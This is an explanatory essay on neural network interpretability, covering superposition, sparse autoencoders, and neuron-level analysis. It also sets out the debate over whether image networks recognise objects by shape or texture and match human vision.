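The absence of a concept can affect a network's decisions in practice. In a further experiment, every harmless skin lesion in the training images had a colourful patch beside it, and the malignant ones had none. A standard correction taught the network not to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. When Hesse and colleagues moved the patches to the malignant lesions, the corrected network still recognised only 17% of them, apparently because it had learned that a missing patch meant cancer. When they penalised that inference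 too, the network recognised 43%.

### More features than units

A unit may also respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One famous unit in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. For several years, the leading explanation for them was superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has units by giving the features overlapping directions.

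Three features can share two units, for example, if the units' activations may be negative. Put the features at equal angles around a circle:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When only the second feature is present, the two activations are −0.5 and 0.87. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and turns negative totals into zero. The totals here are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which become 0, 1 and 0, so the layer recovers all three feature values exactly.

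This arrangement breaks down when features occur together. If the first two are present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87 and the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and both activations are zero. The arrangement works well only if features are rare. If each one independently occurs in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of inputs.

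Neither unit has a sensible label, because the first reacts to all three features and the second to two of them. The network still represents each feature as a direction in the space of the units' activations. A polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that two features could sit at right angles to each other without lining up with the units. Both units would then respond to both features, even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

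### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that split up Gemma's activations in the truth-probe experiment, tries to recover the feature directions from the activations alone. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from a dictionary of directions d:

$$z = f(Wx + b) \qquad \hat{x} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

(Most versions also add a constant.) In the standard version, training lowers the average of

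$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \left( |z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_m| \right)$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second penalises the use of many items from the dictionary. If the dictionary in the two-unit example held only the units' own directions, positive and negative, rebuilding the second feature would take 0.5 of one item and 0.87 of another, for a penalty of 1.37λ. If the dictionary contained the feature's own direction, one item would be enough and the penalty would be λ. Training therefore favours the three true directions, as long as the features are usually present one at a time.

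Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 units and extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic text, DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 researchers scaled the method up to commercial models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. One feature in Claude corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic strengthened it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into its responses.

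Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collect further examples from autoencoders and closely related methods. These examples include features for the symptoms of meningitis, the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia, and numbers between 10 and 20. A feature for the Byzantine Empire was active on English, French and Spanish text, including phrases that used the name "Eastern Empire", so it evidently doesn't depend on one word.

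Autoencoders did less well on tasks with a known right answer. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's output did not beat classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another comparison, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the matching item in the autoencoder. Peng and colleagues note that an autoencoder's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations. They think the method is most useful when researchers don't already know which concepts to look for, such as when they want to learn what makes people click on a headline.

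That is a reasonable defence of using autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but it does not establish whether the dictionary lists the features the model uses.

### Dictionaries with random parts

After sparse autoencoders became popular, many researchers stopped believing that single neurons stand for concepts and came to believe that directions in activation space do. Their evidence was that autoencoders reconstruct activations accurately and that people can interpret the directions they learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) showed that both can be true even when an autoencoder has missed most of the features.

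Researchers created artificial data whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them. As in real models, a few features were common and most were rare. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with exactly as many dictionary items as there were true directions, and looked for the item closest to each direction.

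All four kinds of autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 71%, so their squared error was about 29% of what it would be if they always output the average vector. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active items for each input, recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common, which makes sense because missing a rare feature adds little to the average error.

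Making every feature equally common did not help the weaker designs, which explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine similarity between its true direction and the closest item was above 0.8. One of the weaker designs recovered 3 of 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The failure is therefore avoidable, but one could not have told from the reconstruction error which design had succeeded.

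Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with handicapped ones. In one version they fixed the dictionary at random directions. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each item. On the usual tests, the handicapped autoencoders came close to the ordinary ones:

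| Test | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a neuron or autoencoder feature predicts which texts activate it. A score of 0.90 is not strong evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, because an autoencoder with random components scored 0.87.

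These dictionaries were not entirely random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Where the dictionary was completely fixed, training could still choose which inputs would activate each item. The results therefore show that the usual scores are not enough to distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely arbitrary one, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude, but they don't prove that autoencoders learn nothing.

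Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched items from autoencoders for two image models to labels people had given to photographs. They then edited the photographs to change one thing at a time, such as turning a bird's plain belly into a striped one, and checked whether the matching items switched on or off as they should. Trained autoencoders passed far more often than untrained ones, which scored close to zero. But an untrained autoencoder is easier to beat than the half-trained ones that Korznikov and colleagues used. Simple probes on the same activations also recovered the labels much better than the trained autoencoders did, and the largest dictionaries often responded less reliably to the edits than medium-sized ones.

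### Concepts on curves

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues offered a different explanation for autoencoders' poor results. They argue that many concepts correspond to curves or curved surfaces in the space of activations, called manifolds, rather than to single directions. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week lie around a loop, and temperatures, years and colours also form smooth shapes. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the point for Wednesday to the point for Thursday, the model's predictions changed gradually too, so the shape affects what the model does.

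If the seven days were spaced evenly around a circle, a direction pointing at Wednesday would have a value of 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and −0.22 for Monday and Friday. These values make sense only to someone who knows that the days lie on a circle. The adding network stored its numbers in much the same way, as angles, so a list of separate directions would have been a poor description of how it stored them.

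Two directions are enough to describe a flat circle, but the autoencoders in this study covered each curve with many overlapping items, each active over one stretch. Among the items for calendar years, some tracked the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, and others tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues say that this accounts for several known problems. Two training runs may divide the same curve in different ways, so their dictionaries don't match. Strengthening one item pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it, so the model responds badly. And someone who looks at one item sees only a fragment of the concept.

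Researchers propose recovering the shapes by grouping items according to which are active together and which exclude each other. The technique found the curves they already knew, along with a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call it "a workaround, not a solution", because many items respond to a mixture of things, which makes the groups less distinct. They also admit that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly out of hope.

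Curves may well explain why real dictionaries are unstable, but they cannot explain the failure on artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues built that data entirely from straight directions, as the theory behind autoencoders assumes, and three of the four designs still missed more than 90% of those directions.

### Back to single units

The belief that single neurons stand for human concepts regained support while the view that had replaced it was running into problems. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units in a language model's feed-forward layers describe its computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to blame superposition for polysemantic units in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet).

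Cammarata blames hard-to-interpret units on flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. Almost no units in the network's last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata thinks units that seem to respond to unrelated things have usually spread from one pattern to related ones. For example, a unit might spread from the letters "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and what counts as easy to interpret is partly a matter of judgement.

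Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view of language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what a unit adds to the output as well as what activates it. A unit multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the model's running total, and they translated that vector into words. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels, because the program is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is attributed to John. Judged only by the questions that activate it, the unit would seem to have two unrelated meanings. An automatic description based on what activates the unit did not mention the name.

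Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, but that these units mostly stand for concepts related to the fact. Freiesleben and König did not allow for this situation, in which removing one unit does little even though each unit has a readable role. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that units generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

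In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave technical evidence for Cammarata's view. Both works come from the company Goodfire, and three of the paper's authors also signed the April paper on curves. The team studied a model that sends each token to a few groups of units. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 units in those groups raised the loss by just 2.9%. The team also wrote short descriptions of units and used them to predict when the units would be active, which is a harder test than naming what a unit's strongest examples have in common.

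Critics responded within weeks. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units 23 open models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma needed about twenty times as many units as the smallest. Following how a large model processes a single word therefore requires more reading, even if every unit has a clear description. Another pseudonymous writer, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that this research is meant to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, so the choice of test prompts matters a great deal.

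A unit can also have a clear description without matching a concept that people already had. Tigges and colleagues describe one unit as active on the percent sign in "the 1%" in discussions of wealth inequality. That description is easy to understand, but no language has a word for what the unit detects.

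## Whether networks see and sort images as people do

Researchers can also compare networks with people by ignoring the units and looking only at the answers. By that measure, image networks caught up years ago. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, recall the last contest on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. In 2017, 29 of the 38 competing teams exceeded 95% accuracy, which matched or beat people on the same pictures. It is tempting to go from the same answers to the same process:

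1. The network gives objects the same labels as people do.
2. People recognise objects mainly by their shape.
3. Therefore the network recognises objects mainly by their shape.

There is good evidence that people recognise objects by shape. Adults classify line drawings as quickly as colour photographs, and infants can recognise line drawings the first time they see them. But it follows that networks also use shape only if there is no other way to arrive at the right labels.

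In 2015 the leading researchers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that a network's middle layers detect "parts of familiar objects" and that later layers detect objects as combinations of those parts. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote that year that a network acquires "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". On this account, a network combines edges into wheels and windows, and then combines those into a car.

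Some evidence suggested that networks see and sort images as people do. Pictures of what activates units in later layers often show parts of objects, and one experiment found that networks, like children, give shape more weight than colour. Other results didn't fit, because networks could still classify pictures that a program had scrambled into pure texture, and they were bad at recognising sketches.

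### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide filters across an image, recognize objects by shape or by texture. They first showed people and four networks ordinary photographs of objects, then the same objects as black silhouettes and as edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes and worse still on the edge drawings. This was weak evidence that networks rely on texture, because their training photographs included nothing like a silhouette, and they might have failed for that reason alone.

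They therefore made 1,280 pictures in which the two cues disagree. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Each person saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither cue. Ninety-seven people took part across nine experiments.

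The score, called shape bias, leaves out every answer that matches neither cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50 gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for an image of a cat with elephant skin, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

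BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had built, helped to explain the result. They examine an image in small squares and never relate distant squares to one another. The right label was among the network's top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs with squares 9 pixels wide and 86.4% with squares 33 pixels wide, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore get most of ImageNet right without assembling parts into a whole.

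Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. When trained and tested on these pictures, the BagNet with 9-pixel squares reached only 10.0% accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. After this training, ResNet-50 chose the shape in 81% of the answers that matched either shape or texture on the conflicting pictures, up from 22%. Since the network's design had not changed, the design alone could not have caused the preference for texture.

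The retrained network also handled most kinds of image distortion better, which Geirhos and colleagues attributed to its use of shape. Later work suggested that training on repainted images may help with distortions even when it doesn't increase a network's use of shape.

### How training produces the preference

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of this bias in ordinary training. They first tested whether shape is harder for networks to learn, using large letters made of copies of a smaller letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

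One cause of networks' reliance on texture was random cropping, a routine step in training. Developers train the network on a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, to add variety. A small piece of a dog photograph often shows plenty of fur but not the dog's outline. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. When they kept random crops but made them larger, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer, it reached 62.2%, but ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

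By their figures, the standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of the conflicting pictures and the texture in 48.4%. The score leaves out the other 40% or so, where the network named neither. Hermann and colleagues also found that a classifier could recover more information about shape from the network's later layers than the network's answers reflected. As with the truth probe on Gemma, the network held information that it made little use of in its output.

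They concluded that people and networks may differ mainly in the images they learn from. Bowers and colleagues disagree, citing an experiment in which people and networks learned to sort new figures by either their shape or another cue, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other cues, while networks strongly preferred those cues. Networks that had first been trained to favour shape also preferred them, even when the researchers froze 49 of their 50 layers. So training can teach a network to use shape on one set of pictures without making it rely on shape in general.

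### Removing one cue at a time

For several years, "networks see texture, people see shape" was itself a standard belief. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged it with three objections to the experiment:

- The borrowed textures also carried colour and pieces of shape. A "chair texture" contains recognisable bits of chair.
- Style transfer covered the background as well as the object, so the texture took up more of the picture than the shape did.
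- People answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also pointed out that preferring one of two conflicting cues is different from relying on it. A network might follow texture when it is the more conspicuous cue, yet hardly need it in an ordinary photograph. To measure reliance, they took 800 photographs in 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt its overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

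The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the texture was weak, but only 28% when a fine shuffle disrupted local shape. People also found the fine shuffle hardest, but they kept 76% of their accuracy. Better training closed much of the gap. Of the twelve networks, CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, came closest to people.

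The paper's title goes further than these numbers support. Burgert and colleagues' measurements on such photographs show that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. ResNet-50 might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. People and the standard network also still differed in how much they relied on texture, since people lost 2% of their accuracy when it was weakened and the network lost 20%.

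Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several of the limits. No filter removes one cue completely without affecting the others. Shuffling creates artificial edges between tiles, which may cause errors for reasons unrelated to shape. Some networks were also trained on images with missing pieces, which could have prepared them for shuffled tiles. The researchers chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 was especially confident about them, so the pictures may not be typical.

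A BagNet gets 86% of ImageNet right from squares smaller than the tiles of the fine shuffle, which are about 37 pixels across in a picture 224 pixels wide. Small patches are therefore enough for a network trained to use nothing else, but an ordinary ResNet-50 evidently depends on something that the shuffle destroys.

Networks may rely on stretches of contour longer than a tile but shorter than a whole outline. Bowers and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Nicholas Baker's team altered silhouettes of objects such as a camel. The networks had more trouble when the team made the outline jagged, which disrupts local shape, than when it rearranged the parts, which disrupts overall shape. People had more trouble with the rearranged parts.

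Burgert and colleagues found that the features a network relies on also depend on the subject matter. When they trained the same type of network on other kinds of images, the networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Fields and residential areas have characteristic surfaces but no fixed outline, so a network that sorted them by shape would do badly.

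### Problems with the test itself

Kim, Lee and colleagues re-examined the conflicting pictures in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (March 2026). They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in a sample of them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, their agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. If people cannot agree on what a texture is supposed to be, their failure to choose it is poor evidence that they prefer shape.

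The shape-bias score has problems too. A network whose answers match the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one whose answers match them in 80% and 20%. The test also maps a network's thousand categories onto sixteen. When Kim and colleagues allowed answers from all the networks' categories, the average network's answers matched the shape in only 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%.

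Their replacement test uses separate pictures for each cue. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. The score for a cue depends on how high the right label ranks among all the network's answers:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here N is the number of pictures and r is the rank of the correct label, so a label ranked first counts as 1 and one ranked hundredth counts as 1/100. A standard ResNet-50 was almost equally sensitive to shape and texture, with texture making up 0.49 of the total, whereas its texture preference on the old pictures was 0.77. Kim and colleagues found that among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

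The new test takes its shape score from hourglasses and its texture score from strawberries, so the balance between the two depends partly on which categories the team picked. Kim and colleagues also judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, so it is unlikely to reveal that those expectations were wrong. They admit that they could not entirely separate texture from shape.

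These experiments rule out the simple view of 2015 that networks depend on whole outlines as people do. Standard networks of that period relied heavily on local patterns instead. But the experiments don't support the later slogan that networks see texture rather than shape, because whether a patch of fur counts as texture or as many small shapes is partly a matter of definition.

### Clever Hans

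In early twentieth-century Berlin, a horse called Clever Hans tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof by responding to slight movements that questioners made without realising it. Machine-learning researchers use the horse's name for a program that gets the right answers from a cue nobody meant it to use. Such a program has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training and test data but fails when conditions change.

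In the best-known case, from 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a program that recognised horses in photographs. A heatmap of the pixels that mattered most showed that the program relied on a small source tag, a kind of watermark, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. Without the tag, the program no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the program labelled it a horse. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the program's high accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

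That program was an older kind of image classifier rather than a deep network, but deep networks take shortcuts too, like the network that learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of skin cancer. Bowers and colleagues describe a clearer demonstration by Gaurav Malhotra and others in 2020. The team added a pixel to each training photograph in a way that correlated with the photograph's category, so a network could use either the object or the pixel to classify it. The networks learned to use the pixel, even when a person could hardly see it.

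When the position of a single pixel is enough to identify an object's category, a network could give every answer a person would give while ignoring the object. Matching answers therefore do not show that the network and the person use the same process. Moving the pixel would expose the shortcut, but someone would first have to suspect that the pixel was a cue.

Reliance on texture is harder to classify. Elephant skin is strong evidence of an elephant almost everywhere except in psychology experiments, so a network that relies on it has learned a regularity that holds beyond one collection of photographs. The network will still fail on a line drawing, because the drawing lacks that texture.

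### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. For example, a network may confidently label an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though the photograph still looks exactly like a dog to a person. Researchers had mostly regarded such failures as aberrations caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the huge number of possible images.

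Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the network is responding to something real. Suppose there are two categories, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and that a feature f turns each image x into a number with an average of zero. The feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

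It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst change δ from a permitted set of small changes Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature that detects floppy ears is probably both useful for recognizing dogs and hard to manipulate, since slight changes to each pixel can't remove a dog's ears. Other features might respond to faint patterns that go with dogs in real photographs but that an attacker can easily reverse. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not an attacker can easily manipulate it.

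To find out whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another category, say "cat".
2. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", though to a person it still showed a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

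On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the new network classified 63.3% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the original network, the new one should have learned nothing about real cats.

In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that, for example, every dog was labeled a cat. A network that learned from the visible shapes would therefore call real dogs cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned something in the alterations that also occurs in real photographs of the new category.

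Networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same faint patterns, which explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that the ones that learned best from the mislabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with examples made for the original network. They also concluded that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't see, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

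Later work has disputed how much the experiment explains and what the patterns are. Ilyas and colleagues themselves conceded in a footnote that adversarial examples may have other causes, and cited some made by Preetum Nakkiran that contain no pattern a new network can learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible patterns are as useful as they seem, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

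The patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could disturb a whisker detector without noticeably changing the picture. The paper offers this explanation as a hypothesis, but it would fit the evidence that networks depend heavily on local shape.

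### A horse that really can count

If a network can use real patterns that people cannot perceive, sorting images differently from people isn't always a fault. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that researchers need to work out whether such patterns are suitable for scientific study or only artefacts of the way networks process data.

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) contrasts two ways a network can succeed. In the Clever Hans problem, the network uses subtle patterns that don't hold beyond its training and test data. In the more optimistic case, which Boge calls "Actually Smart Hans", it uses patterns that do hold more widely, but for which humans have no concept. The network predicts well, but its predictions don't explain the patterns behind them, so people can predict things they don't understand.

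Boge's leading example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins. At a 2020 contest, it predicted structures to within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said AlphaFold had improved predictions without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

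Boge adopts a modest account of concepts, on which an animal has a concept only if it can combine it with other concepts, use it when the thing is absent and revise it in the light of experience. Boge credits such networks only with "functional concept proxies", internal structures that serve some of the functions of concepts but fail where a real concept would not. A network's error on an adversarial example is plausibly a failure of this kind.

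Nobody can tell from accuracy alone whether a network has learned a shortcut or made a discovery, because in both cases it does well on the test data and people cannot see how. Scientists have to test it under new conditions, as the protein contest did by using structures that the entrants had not seen.

### Predicting the activity of neurons

Another argument for likeness comes from brain recordings. Researchers show pictures to a monkey, record how strongly neurons respond in the inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, and run a network on the same pictures. They then predict each neuron's response from the network's activations:

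$$\hat r_j = w_{j1}a_1 + w_{j2}a_2 + \dots + w_{jn}a_n + b_j$$

Here r̂ is the predicted response of neuron j, the a's are the activations of n units, and a standard statistical procedure chooses the weights. Neural predictivity measures how well these predictions match the real responses. Brain-Score, a public ranking that included over 200 networks when Bowers and colleagues wrote, combines neural predictivity scores with comparisons of behaviour. Its developers say it measures how similar a network is to the brain's mechanisms for recognising objects.

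The calculation is essentially a linear probe with a neuron's response in place of a label, and it has the same limitation. It can show that the network's activations carry information that varies with the neuron's response, but not that the network and the brain arrived at that information in the same way. Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, who note that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, even though the two work differently.

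Representational similarity analysis compares a network's responses to pictures with a brain's. For every pair of pictures, researchers measure how different the network's two activation vectors are and how different the brain's two responses are. The score is the correlation between these two sets of differences. Marin Dujmović and colleagues trained networks on photographs with added patches of pixels that revealed the category. For some positions of the patches, such a network matched recordings from monkeys as well as a network trained on normal photographs did. In unpublished work, the same team found that neural predictivity, a related measure, also rose sharply when the pictures contained the patches. A network can therefore score highly even if it relies on a process that monkeys don't use.

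The scores are also unstable. The comparison with inferotemporal cortex rested on five studies of three monkeys in total. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of recordings from the first visual area of the cortex, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another set from the same area, with 0.245. Even untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain responses fairly well.

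### Making the same mistakes

Comparing errors gives a stricter test of behaviour than comparing accuracy. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on whether they get a picture right in 68% of cases by luck (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Error consistency corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the two actually agree on 80% of pictures, κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, close to the level people reach with one another on distorted images. In 2020 Geirhos and others found that agreement between a range of networks and people barely exceeded chance. One of the networks was CORnet-S, which some researchers had called the best model of this part of the brain. Networks trained on far more images, such as CLIP, later did better. But for pictures reduced to their edges, Bowers and colleagues report a κ of only 0.17 for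 the ten networks at the top of Brain-Score.

They recommend controlled experiments, in which researchers change one property of an image and see whether people and networks react alike. In one such experiment, people learned to recognise simple figures made of lines. They often confused a figure with a version in which two lines had moved but kept their relations to the other lines, such as above or below. They rarely confused it with a version in which one such relation had changed, even though that version shared more pixels with the original. Networks confused the original with both versions, even after explicit training on the relations.

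Bowers and colleagues conclude that deep networks "account for almost no results from psychological research". Some of their evidence, the networks' preference for texture, has weakened since. Other experiments have found similarities between networks and people. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that, in a controlled test, changes to the strength of the visual signal affected both in the same way. The paper suggests that this may come from the images rather than from any mechanism inherent to the network, so even agreement in a controlled experiment should be interpreted cautiously.

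### What the critics of the critics said

The journal published Bowers and colleagues' article with many replies. In one of them, *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), some of whom developed the Brain-Score benchmark, complained that the critics offered no alternative model and favoured a separate small theory for each phenomenon. They promised to add new comparisons between networks and people to the benchmark. This would help only if the benchmark reported the comparisons separately. Brain-Score already included an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings, but it averaged the results, so the score did not show the effect of removing colour and texture.

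In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) replied that researchers can use such networks to state many hypotheses about how vision works. If so, one network's failure doesn't discredit the rest, and one network's success on a benchmark isn't evidence that deep networks in general work like the brain.

Several replies blamed how the networks were trained. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, wanted training tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding a scene and preparing to act. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, had already given an example of better training. Standard networks had unusual difficulty with fine, random visual noise, but less difficulty than people with smoother noise.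 After training on noisy pictures, networks matched people better on both kinds and could predict how much noise would stop people from recognising a given image.

More training data does not guarantee that networks see and sort images as people do. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, reported that the mismatch between networks' strategies and people's was getting worse as networks grew larger. Another reply cited a transformer trained on four billion images that did much better on comparisons of behaviour. Both findings can be correct if larger networks give more human-like answers for less human-like reasons. People overlook this possibility when they infer a network's process from its answers.

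In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues denied that they wanted to abandon deep networks, and pointed out that improving them was the first of four approaches they had recommended. But they rejected many commentators' demand that a serious model of vision be able to process photographs. An older model called JIM recognises only simple line drawings, so it cannot be scored on a benchmark made of photographs, but it explains people's sensitivity to the relations between parts.

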